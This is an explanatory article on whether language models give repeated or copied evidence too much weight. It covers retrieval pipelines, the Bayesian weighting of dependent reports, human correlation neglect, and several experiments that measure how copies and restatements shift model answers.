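# Do language models treat repeated evidence as stronger evidence?

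## What repeated evidence is and how it reaches a language model

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, often answer questions using documents that a search system supplies along with the question. Several of those documents may come from the same source. Suppose a user asks how well a new electric-car battery lasts, and the search returns articles from a trade magazine, a regional newspaper and a technology site. All three report that the battery keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges, but the journalists all took this from one press release by the manufacturer, and none of them tested the battery. The three articles are only one piece of evidence, because if the press release is wrong, they are all wrong.

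Double counting means treating dependent reports like these as if each were independent evidence. The preprint *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) lists three settings where a model can do this, which are answering from retrieved documents, pooling the reports of several models, and drawing on a stored memory. Another preprint, *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), distinguishes the number of records that a search returns from the number of "roots", the processes that generated the information. The battery case has three records and one root. The number of roots depends on the claim. If each journalist had phoned a different dealer about the price, the three articles would have three roots for the price but still one for the capacity.

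### From a question to a prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text it has received so far. Training stores information in the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network. Information that is newer or more private than the training data has to be supplied in the prompt. Researchers call the instructions, earlier conversation, question and any supplied documents the context. All of it must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to answer a question.

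Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) imitated such a system in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They began with contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model rewrote each question as an affirmative and a negative statement, and the researchers collected the top 20 Google results for each statement. They split the plain text of each page into 512-token windows, with a new window starting every 256 tokens. A smaller model scored each window for relevance to the question, and the highest-scoring window from each page became a candidate for the prompt. The final prompt contained the question, one paragraph supporting "Yes" and one supporting "No".

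Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings. A prompt built this way includes no provenance (a record of where the information came from and who passed it on) beyond what the wording of a paragraph reveals. In the battery case, the model might receive three paragraphs with no sign that they were based on a press release.

Commercial systems work in much the same way at larger scale. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a service that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, describes a tool that splits each file into 800-token chunks. The tool turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare meanings. When a question comes in, the tool rewrites it, breaks it into several searches if it is complex, searches by both keyword and meaning, re-ranks the results and adds up to 20 chunks to the prompt.

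### How one claim arrives several times

The most familiar source of repeated evidence is the web, where newspapers print the same agency story and encyclopedias have mirror sites, so one text appears at many addresses. A retrieval system can also create copies of a single document. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that a database may index one passage under two identifiers, and that a keyword search and a semantic search may both return the same entry. Rephrasing a query also produces repeats, as Wan and colleagues noticed when their affirmative and negative searches returned many of the same pages.

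Overlapping chunks can also repeat evidence, though less obviously. In OpenAI's file search, consecutive chunks share 400 of their 800 tokens by default. Every token in a long document, except the first and last 400, therefore appears in two chunks, so the sentence about the 90% could reach the prompt twice from one article. Because the two chunks differ at their edges, a filter that removes only identical chunks keeps both, as Schelpe notes.

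It is less clear how often exact copies turn up. Schelpe, who makes a deduplication tool, writes that 15 retrieved chunks are frequently five distinct passages, each returned about three times. His measurements vary too much to support that as a general figure. Removing identical passages cut the text by 0.16% in a set of standard academic collections, and by 24.03% in a collection he built to resemble company files, using Wikipedia revisions, successive versions of papers and Stack Exchange answers.

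Agents can also introduce repeated evidence. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools, and it may keep notes for later use. If it saves the press release on Monday and the newspaper article on Tuesday, its memory holds two entries that trace back to one origin. It may also store its own conclusion, a step known as write-back, and a later search can return that conclusion next to the article it came from, as if the two were independent. Other agents can pass the claim along too. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, call a messenger a "relay" if it transmits a record faithfully and adds no observation of its own. Even agents that do their own work may add less than they appear to. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less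 independent information than three messages suggest.

### Redundancy in real collections

A collection of documents can repeat a fact in different words as well as in identical text. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, measured this in four collections of between 3,000 and 4,100 passages each. They used a language model to break every passage into atomic facts, the smallest statements that stand alone, and kept the most useful ones. For each of these, they compared embeddings to find similar facts in other passages, and a model then judged whether the two facts stated the same thing. The redundancy of a collection is the share of facts whose content also appears in a different passage.

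| Collection | Contents | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Annual reports of six US technology companies, 2023–2024 | 63.2% |
| Patent | US patent documents from five technical areas, 2023–2024 | 49.7% |
| Legal | United States Code, 2023 | 25.1% |
| General-Wiki | Wikipedia passages from an older question-answering benchmark | 1.4% |

There is probably some measurement error, but the gap between the first row and the last is large enough to remain even if there is a good deal of it. Eight researchers re-judged 480 items from two other steps of the pipeline, and their verdicts matched the judge model's on 75.4% of items in one step and 70.4% in the other. The finance sample is also narrow, since it covers only six technology companies. The measure also doesn't record where repeated information originated. This is usually clear in annual reports, because a sales figure that appears twice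 in one company's filings comes from that company both times, but two patents might describe the same effect from separate experiments.

Near-duplicate passages may also crowd other evidence out of search results. On finance questions that needed one fact, the search model Qwen3-8B placed the required passage among its first ten results 90.1% of the time. On questions that needed four facts, it found all four 8.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee think near-duplicates took up the ten places. That is plausible, but across the three specialised collections, the failures correlated more closely with the overall similarity of the passages than with the share of repeated facts.

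### Four kinds of agreement

When several passages agree, four different things may be going on, and experiments often run them together. The battery claim can illustrate each.

A copy is the same text from the same origin, supplied again. The trade magazine's article appears word for word on a partner site, or the search returns it twice. The second appearance tells the reader nothing new about the battery. (People do tend to rate a statement as truer once they have met it before, the illusory truth effect, but that is a fact about readers.)

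A restatement gives the same information from the same origin in different words, as in the newspaper's rewrite of the press release. It looks more like separate reporting than a copy does, and a filter for identical text will not catch it, but it provides no more evidence about the battery's capacity than a copy would.

A majority exists when more named sources support one side than the other, as when three outlets report 90% and a consumer magazine reports 70%. Only the names are counted, so the majority is the same whether the three outlets ran their own tests or all rewrote the press release.

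Independent corroboration is agreement between sources whose errors have no common cause. Suppose a university laboratory buys cells in a shop, charges them 2,000 times and measures 90%, and a taxi company's service records give the same figure for its cars. A faulty instrument in the laboratory could not have altered the taxi company's records. But if the manufacturer had picked the laboratory's cells, the laboratory's result and the press release could be wrong for the same reason. Source dependence measures how far reports share their errors in this way, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much an in-between case should count can be calculated.

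*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates the effect of repeated text from the effect of extra names by comparing three conditions. Its prompts contain tables about invented people, places and products, and set a government source against social media users. The same table appears twice under one user's name in the first condition, twice under two users' names in the second, and once with both names in the heading in the third. None of the conditions tests independent corroboration, because the prompts don't specify whether the two users found the fact separately. A model that gives two names more weight than one is therefore not clearly making a mistake.

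Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the press-release case. They invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four short texts in different genres that all restated one campaign brief. For comparison, they wrote four texts with separate origins in a laboratory, a test panel, an endurance trial and service data. They left the labels for these origins out of the prompt. They also prove that if the same visible text could have come from one origin or from several, no procedure that reads only the text can always tell which. This limits what anyone can fairly expect of a model. A careful human reader might be just as unable to tell whether three articles that never mention a press release were based on the same one.

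### Knowledge conflicts

Most experiments on repetition set the repeated claim against a competing one, because repeating an undisputed claim can do little to change the model's answer. A disagreement between passages in the prompt, or between the prompt and what the model learned in training, is called a knowledge conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), whose terms later papers have kept, adds a third kind, disagreement within the model's own knowledge.

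In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as when the model learned that this line of batteries keeps 80% and the articles report 90%. Outdated training data or false information in the documents can cause this. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied passages contradict each other, as when the consumer magazine's 70% disagrees with the other three articles. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a clash between an agent's memory and its stored procedures as a special case of inter-context conflict. In an intra-memory conflict, the model contradicts itself without any documents, answering 80% to one phrasing of the question and 85% to another. These conflicts still matter for experiments that add evidence, because Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that context changes a model's answer less easily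 on facts the model is inconsistent about.

Copies do their work mainly in inter-context conflicts, where they can pile up on one side.

### How researchers measure a model's belief

Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers exploit this by asking a question with two options, A and B, and reading off the probabilities of those two letters. They usually rescale the pair so that it adds up to one:

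P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, then P(A) is 0.75. If a company does not release these probabilities, researchers can instead count how often the model picks each option.

A single probability does not show how much the evidence changed the model's answer, so many studies also need a baseline. The simplest baseline is the same question with no documents, and the shift is P(A) with the evidence minus P(A) without it. The baseline can be high if the model learned the answer in training. Cho and Lee found that GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 73.69% of their Wikipedia questions with no documents, compared with 25.00% of their patent questions. Schuster and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented people and products, which the model could not have learned about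 in training.

The papers use different baselines, which is easy to miss when comparing their numbers. Schuster and colleagues start from a prompt that contains both conflicting tables but doesn't name their sources. The shift from this baseline therefore measures the effect of adding the names, and they measure repetition by how much that shift changes when a table appears twice. Zhang and colleagues compare matched prompts that differ in one feature, such as whether two speakers pass on the same record or separate records, and report the change in the share of choices. They set no correct answer for conflicts that the evidence doesn't resolve.

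A flip is a change in the model's answer after someone adds evidence. Flips are easy to understand and match what a user would notice, but they are a coarse measure. When a model chooses between two answers, a rise in the probability of one from 0.49 to 0.51 is a flip, but a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 is not.

Asking a model which source it finds convincing is a poor guide to which source it will follow. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between the ratings that models gave to paragraphs and the paragraphs whose answers they adopted. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the results in 38 of 195 comparisons were significantly opposite to the models' behaviour when sources conflicted. "Belief" here therefore means the measured behaviour (the probability, the shift or the flip) and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

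Researchers have two main views of how language models treat repeated evidence. Some think that repeating a claim's text gives the claim more weight in a model's answer. Others think that models discount copies, sometimes almost completely, and that the remaining error varies too much between models for any general rule.

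## How much a repeated report should count

To judge whether a model gives copies too much weight, researchers need to know how much weight each report deserves. They can calculate this exactly using probability theory if they know how the reports came about. The calculation is simplest for a yes-or-no claim, such as the claim that the electric-car battery keeps at least 85% of its capacity after 2,000 charges. The manufacturer's figure of 90% supports this claim, and the consumer magazine's figure of 70% counts against it.

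### Independent reports and copies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Suppose a source is right with probability r, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, the source supports it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source supports it only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. A supporting report therefore multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). A second supporting report multiplies them by the same factor again, provided that the two sources make their mistakes independently. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so on the log-odds scale each independent report adds

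log(r / (1 − r))

and a report against the claim subtracts the same amount. A source that is right half the time adds log 1, which is zero, because its reports are no better than coin tosses.

A copy also adds no evidence, but for a different reason. A partner site that reprints everything the trade magazine publishes would have reprinted the article whether or not the battery lasts. The reprint is equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the odds that the battery lasts by 1.

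If r = 0.65 and the odds start even, one supporting report raises the odds to 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, which is a probability of 0.65. Three independent supporting reports raise them to 1.857³, or 6.405, which is a probability of about 0.865. Three copies of one report leave the probability at 0.65.

The difference matters more when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the consumer magazine, also right with probability 0.65, reports against the claim. If the three supporting reports are independent, the magazine's report cancels one of them, and the remaining two give the claim a probability of 0.775. If the three are copies, they count as a single report, which the magazine's report cancels, so the probability is 0.5. A model that counted the copies as independent would put the odds in favor of the claim at more than three to one when they should be even.

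These calculations assume that the reader knows which reports are copies. In the preprint *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calculates the error that results when the reader doesn't know. Two matching reports with r = 0.65 justify a probability of 0.65 if one is a copy of the other and 0.775 if they are independent. A reader who sees only the reports must give the same probability either way, so the answer will be off by at least half the gap, about 0.06, in at least one case.

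### Reports that share some of their errors

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two journalists may start from the same press release, but one also phones an engineer and the other looks up last year's tests. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that estimate a quantity with correlated errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

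k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Bara derives the same formula from a model of reports with a shared origin. Each report's error has one part that comes from the origin and is common to all the reports, and another that is its own. If a single report's error has variance 1, the common part contributes ρ and the report's own part 1 − ρ. Averaging k reports divides the variance of the second part by k but leaves that of the common part unchanged, so the average has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. The average of n independent reports has variance 1/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

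When the correlation ρ is 0, k reports are worth k independent ones, and when ρ is 1, they are worth only one. In between, each extra report adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, three reports are worth 1.875 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and the limit is 3.33. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low".

Bara also measured how much damage the wrong assumption does. A small language model read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and estimated the total from the figures in them. Each memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount. Bara then pooled the estimates with a statistical formula that treated them as independent, and checked how often its 95% intervals contained the true revenue. With one reading of one memo, they did so 94.0% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, they did so 26.3%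 of the time. The number of readings was not the problem in itself. When 16 readings came from 16 separately generated memos, the same formula reached 92.7%, which was as good as a formula that took account of origins. (The pooling was done outside the model, so this experiment doesn't test whether models double count.)

The readings shared more than the memo's error, because the same model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between these misreadings at 0.719. Combined with the memo's own error, that implies a total correlation of about 0.81, so 32 readings provide roughly as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Bara treats this part of the analysis as exploratory because the decision to run it came after a simpler version had fitted the data poorly. The result suggests that sending one document to many agents built on the same model adds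 very little information.

### A binary world with exact answers

The formula is exact only for numerical estimates with normal errors. For yes-or-no reports, Shao and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answer can be calculated for every possible set of reports. It has a hidden state, either 1 or 0, and two sources. Each source takes its own reading of the state, which is correct with probability a. It then issues three reports of that reading, each independently flipped with probability e. The model being tested sees all six reports and has to give the probability that the state is 1.

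In the battery case, a source's reading would be like a press release, and its three reports would be like three newspaper articles, each with some chance of flipping the press release's claim to its opposite. An error in the reading affects all three reports, whereas a flip affects only the report in which it occurs.

Shao and colleagues wanted to vary the dependence between reports without making any single report more or less reliable. A report is right if the reading is right and doesn't flip, or if the reading is wrong and does flip, so

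r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

They held r at 0.65. They defined dependence, δ, as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another report from the same source is right. Choosing r and δ fixes the other two quantities:

e = (1 − √(1 − 4(1 − δ)r(1 − r))) / 2

a = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

The prompt contains all of these numbers, along with the starting probability of the state and the source of each report. The model therefore doesn't need to guess how reliable or how dependent the reports are. Since the way the reports were produced is fully known, Bayes' rule gives a single correct probability, the exact posterior, and any distance from it is an error in weighing the evidence. (Two of the four commercial models came extremely close to it, and the other two did not.)

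Suppose the dependence is 0.3, which makes a 0.749 and e 0.199, and all three reports from one source are 1. If the state is 1, either the reading was right and no report flipped it, with probability 0.749 × 0.801³ = 0.385, or the reading was wrong and all three flipped it, with probability 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.002. The total is 0.387. If the state is 0, the same calculation with a and 1 − a swapped gives 0.135. The three reports therefore multiply the odds by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.741. Together they add 1.702 times as much to the log-odds as one independent report.

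| Dependence | Probability that the reading is right | Probability that a report flips it | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.650 |

Most of the gain from repeated reports comes from the first few. At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report is worth 0.527 of an independent one and the third is worth 0.176. At 0.6, the figures are 0.243 and 0.031. No number of reports can reveal more than the source's reading, so the probability can't rise above the chance that the reading is right. At 0.6, the probability after three reports equals that limit to three decimal places.

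Clemen and Winkler's formula, with ρ set to the same values, gives weights of 1.875 and 1.364, while the exact weights are 1.702 and 1.274. The formula is good enough as a rough guide, since at a dependence of 0.3 it would give a probability of 0.761 instead of 0.741. It is too coarse for judging a model whose answers are within 0.01 of the correct probability.

Dependence lowers the worth of reports only when they agree. If two reports from a source are 1 and the third is 0, the source is worth exactly one independent report at every dependence below 1. One of the two supporting reports and the opposing report cancel, whatever the reading was, and a single report remains. (At a dependence of 1 there are no flips, so a source can't contradict itself.)

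The two sources are independent, so we add their weights. If all six reports are 1 and the dependence is 0.3, the reports are worth about 3.4 independent ones, and the probability is 0.892. Counting all six at full weight would give 0.976.

A reader can also give repeated reports too little weight. In the first row of the table, the three reports share a source label, but the source's reading is always right and every error comes from a separate flip, so the reports are as independent as reports from three strangers. A reader who saw the shared label and counted them once would answer 0.65 when the evidence supports 0.865. An instruction to count each source once can therefore make a good answer worse.

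### When repetition is informative

Bara's general test is that a report adds nothing if it gives no further information about the claim to someone who already has the earlier reports. Neither a shared origin nor identical wording is enough to establish that a report adds nothing.

Repetition is most clearly informative when the reports come from separate observers, like the laboratory and the taxi company that both measured 90%. Reports based on the same observation can also add evidence if their errors are separate. If three engineers separately read the same noisy charging data and agree, they are less likely to have misread it, although the sensor could still be faulty. A restatement can also include something the first report left out. For example, the second newspaper may mention that the manufacturer ran its test at 20°C, which matters to a driver in a cold country.

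A source's decision to repeat itself can also be evidence. Suppose the manufacturer keeps testing the battery after its first press release, and would withdraw a false claim with probability 0.5 but never a true one. A year later, it publishes the same sentence again. This repetition is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds. After one report with r = 0.65, it raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.65 to 0.788, slightly more than a second independent report of the same reliability would. An archived copy of the first press release would add no evidence, because it would exist even if the manufacturer had withdrawn the claim.

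Repetition by other people can also be evidence if they choose what to repeat. If three editors each check a company's record before printing its claims, the fact that all three printed a claim is some evidence that the company is reliable, but it is no evidence if they print whatever they receive. Bara notes that language models complicate this, because a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training, and the paraphrase then contains information that the original did not.

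A reader can reasonably give some weight to a majority of reports, even when their origins are unknown. Suppose a reader meets three reports and, before looking at them, thinks it equally likely that they are independent and that they are copies of one report. All three turn out to support the claim. Copies always agree, whereas three independent reports with r = 0.65 agree only 32% of the time, so the agreement raises the probability of copying to about 76%. Averaging the two cases with these new weights gives the claim a probability of 0.70. The reader should therefore move towards the majority, but much less than three independent reports would justify. If a model sides with the majority in an experiment, that is an error only if the prompt makes clear that the reports depend on each other, or if the model moves further than any reasonable guess about their origins would allow.

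The classic argument for trusting large majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem. It says that if jurors err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. As Bara notes, Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that this guarantee can fail when all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence. Adding jurors makes it clearer what the evidence suggests, but if the evidence is misleading, the majority can still be wrong however large the jury is.

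### How people compare with the standard

People often fall short of this standard, even when they know exactly how their information was produced. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants in Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each generated an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could recover each missing estimate by doubling an average and subtracting A's estimate, so both groups had the same information.

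In one task, the container held 10 items and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate is their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, whose mean is 9.88 because A's 12 is part of all four. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of ten such tasks, the groups differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts. Participants who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, close to half of what people typically earned for accuracy. Double counting moved their answers too far toward A's estimate, but that estimate was as likely to be low as high, so their errors had no consistent direction overall.

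Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the correlation between reports. The median participant scored 0.68 with the averages and 0.05 without them. Most people either undid the averaging correctly or ignored it completely. Tripling the pay made people take longer, but the median was still 0.65. The median fell to zero in a version with only two computers and one average.

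That last result suggests that people can do the arithmetic but often fail to notice that they need to. Two other variations support this. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the arithmetic simple and increased only the number of messages, neglect went up again. When the same people worked with both the plain estimates and the averages, which drew their attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly. (Economists call the same failure persuasion bias when it concerns opinions that people hear from one another.)

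News readers have to work out for themselves which reports share a source. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019, *The Illusion of Consensus*) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when the agreeing sources all relied on one primary source as when they relied on independent ones. In one experiment, participants read news articles about a claim, such as that a new tax policy would boost growth. The articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one, and both sets raised confidence above a baseline with no consensus.

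Later findings are more mixed. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that found a small preference for independent experts. In one, only 23% of participants showed the preference consistently. In another, it appeared only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Some participants in earlier work explained that an expert cited by so many outlets must be especially credible. This inference is sensible if the outlets chose their expert carefully, so equal confidence in repeated and independent consensus isn't always double counting.

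Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that three or four repetitions were too few to reveal a difference. They showed people invented social media posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops, starting with one post for and one against. Each of three further rounds added three posts in favour. One group saw posts that each cited a new expert, while the other saw different outlets cite the same expert in different words. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after every round.

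Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups in the first round. After that, it kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the group that saw the same one. A second experiment, in which the posts opposed the crops, produced the same pattern with stronger statistical evidence. People therefore eventually discount a repeated source, perhaps because the repeated name is hard to miss after seven or ten posts. Suspicion could also explain the levelling off, since earlier research suggests that heavy repetition can look like an attempt to persuade.

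In the first round, three extra posts from the same expert moved people about as much as posts from three new experts did, even though the extra posts deserved almost no weight if the expert was only repeating an opinion. The study may also overstate how well people tell repeated reports from independent ones. It used a single topic, and Connor Desai and colleagues excluded 35 of 313 participants, some because they misremembered which experts had appeared. People who hadn't noticed that the expert was always the same were among the most likely to be excluded.

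## The case that models count copies as support

Many researchers think language models double count repeated evidence. If they are right, a model would give the three articles based on the battery manufacturer's press release more weight than the consumer magazine's test just because there are three of them.

Two early studies of knowledge conflicts, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found that models tend to side with the majority of the passages they receive. Neither study distinguished copies of one source from independent sources, so siding with the majority was not clearly a mistake. Wan and colleagues could not have detected this effect because their prompts contained only one paragraph for each answer. More recent experiments vary the number of texts and the number of sources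 separately.

### Repeated text or extra names

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took tables about 373 invented subjects and made altered versions that each changed one detail, which produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, with everything else the same.

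Each model chose between the two details by answering A or B. Many models favoured one position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered detail about half the time, which suggests neither version was more plausible in itself.

They measured preferences as the shift from the baseline without source names:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

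A model's preference for one kind of source over another is the change in the probability of A when A is attributed to the first kind and B to the second, averaged over all the pairs. For example, if naming a government registry for A and a social media user for B raises the average probability of A from 0.50 to 0.60, the preference for the government source is 10 percentage points.

The models largely favored the same sources. The combined ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals (social media users and people identified by name). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, replaced the answer letters with numbers, or made the sources less prominent.

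To test whether repetition could overturn this ranking, the researchers set one government table against each of the three conditions introduced earlier. The gap in the results table is the change in preference, in percentage points, compared with a prompt where one social media user supplied one table.

| Social media side of the prompt | Names | Tables | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
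| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government. When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's answer. Adding a second name to the second table increased the gap by only about 4 points. Repeating the table therefore produced almost all of the effect, even though it added no evidence and a second source might have.

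Repetition also swayed models when the repeated table had no named source. Most models preferred a sourced table to an unsourced one when each appeared once, but followed the unsourced table when it appeared twice. The effect was even stronger when neither table had a source, so the source names must have had some influence. Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but rarely removed it. Fine-tuning one small model reduced it by up to 79.2%.

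The cause is slightly unclear because the prompts gave each table its own letter, so the second copy appeared as "Table C". The models might have responded to the repeated wording or to the number of separately labelled records. In either case, they weren't responding to the number of sources.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, preprint, November 2026) suggests that names can matter more than this. The researchers gave four models short news reports from invented outlets and asked whether the claim in them was true or false. They used 80 false claims about invented people. The models could not have known that these were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims.

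| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

With phi4, a Microsoft model, three copies from one outlet raised acceptance of the claims from 21% to 62%, and spreading the copies over three outlets raised it to 90%. Llama 3.2 responded only to the extra outlets, and accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

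This conflicts with the results of Schuster and colleagues, who also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and found that it followed one user's repeated table. But Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two conflicting answers, whereas Metales and colleagues asked them to accept or reject a claim that nothing in the prompt disputed, and used a compressed version of the model. It isn't clear which difference matters, but repeated text alone doesn't change every model's answers in every task.

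Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, showed a large effect of copies when Metales and colleagues let the models answer "Unsure". It accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies. The forced choice between true and false had hidden much of this effect. Under that format, acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant because 12 answers changed from true to false while 22 changed the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to show an effect, since it accepted 93% of the claims after a single report.

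Most of these prompts did not specify who had copied whom. In another version, Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Three copies should then have had no more effect than one report. Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims, compared with 6% after one report, and phi4 accepted 82%, compared with 21%. This is the clearest evidence of double counting in the study, because the prompt stated how the reports were related. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them after one report with no note.

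### The same content in different words

Naphade (2026) tested restatements in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a dataset of real web pages. It contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches. Two language models labelled the answer each document supported, and Naphade dropped questions on which they disagreed.

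Naphade first asked four models the questions with no documents. For a random sample of 200 questions, the models then received growing sets of up to ten documents that all opposed their original answer. In one condition, the documents came from different web pages. In the other, Naphade generated them by rewriting a single page with an OpenAI model. The table shows how often an answer flipped at any point and, for answers that flipped, the average number of documents it took.

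| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, restatements | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Restatements flipped more answers than distinct documents did in every model, by 6.4 to 11.9 percentage points. Taken at face value, this seems worse than double counting, because a model that treated restatements as fully independent would be swayed equally by both. Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect in people and concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus.

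There is reason to doubt this comparison, however. With only one or two documents in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often when they came from the distinct set. Restatements changed it more often only as the sets grew. A single document can't repeat anything, so the larger early effect of the distinct documents suggests that the two sets of texts differed in some other way.

Quality is one likely difference. The labelling models rated three-quarters of the documents as weak. One document that supposedly argues against the economic benefits of diamond mining is an entry from a list of references. Adding a page like that to a good one could weaken the case, whereas ten rewrites of a good page all stay relevant. A model also wrote the restatements, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text generated by language models.

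There may also have been more restatements than distinct documents. GroupQA has an average of fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so there would often have been too few distinct documents to reach ten, but a model can write as many restatements as needed. Because a flip at any set size counted, the restatements may have had more chances to change the answer.

With 200 questions, a flip rate near 70% also has a margin of error of about 6 points. All four models showed the same pattern, which strengthens the result, but less than four independent confirmations would, because the models answered questions from the same dataset and any flaw in it could affect them all.

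The figures for restatements alone are more convincing. When restatements changed the model's answer, it took about two on average. So in many cases the model kept its answer after reading the first version of the page, then changed it after reading another version with the same content. Some of these answers may have been so close that any change to the prompt could have flipped them, but extra evidence can't explain the changes unless the rewriting added information.

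The advantage of restatements shrank when Naphade gave the models one document for each answer before adding more to one side. The models then needed more documents to change their answers and changed them much less often. In Llama-3.1-70B, restatements lost their effect faster than distinct documents did, as they should. The smaller models were less consistent, and restatements still had the stronger effect in some of their tests. A search on a disputed question will often return pages from both sides, so these results matter for the case against the models. When the models received all the documents for a question, from both sides, they changed their original answers only 10.4% to 21.5% of the time.

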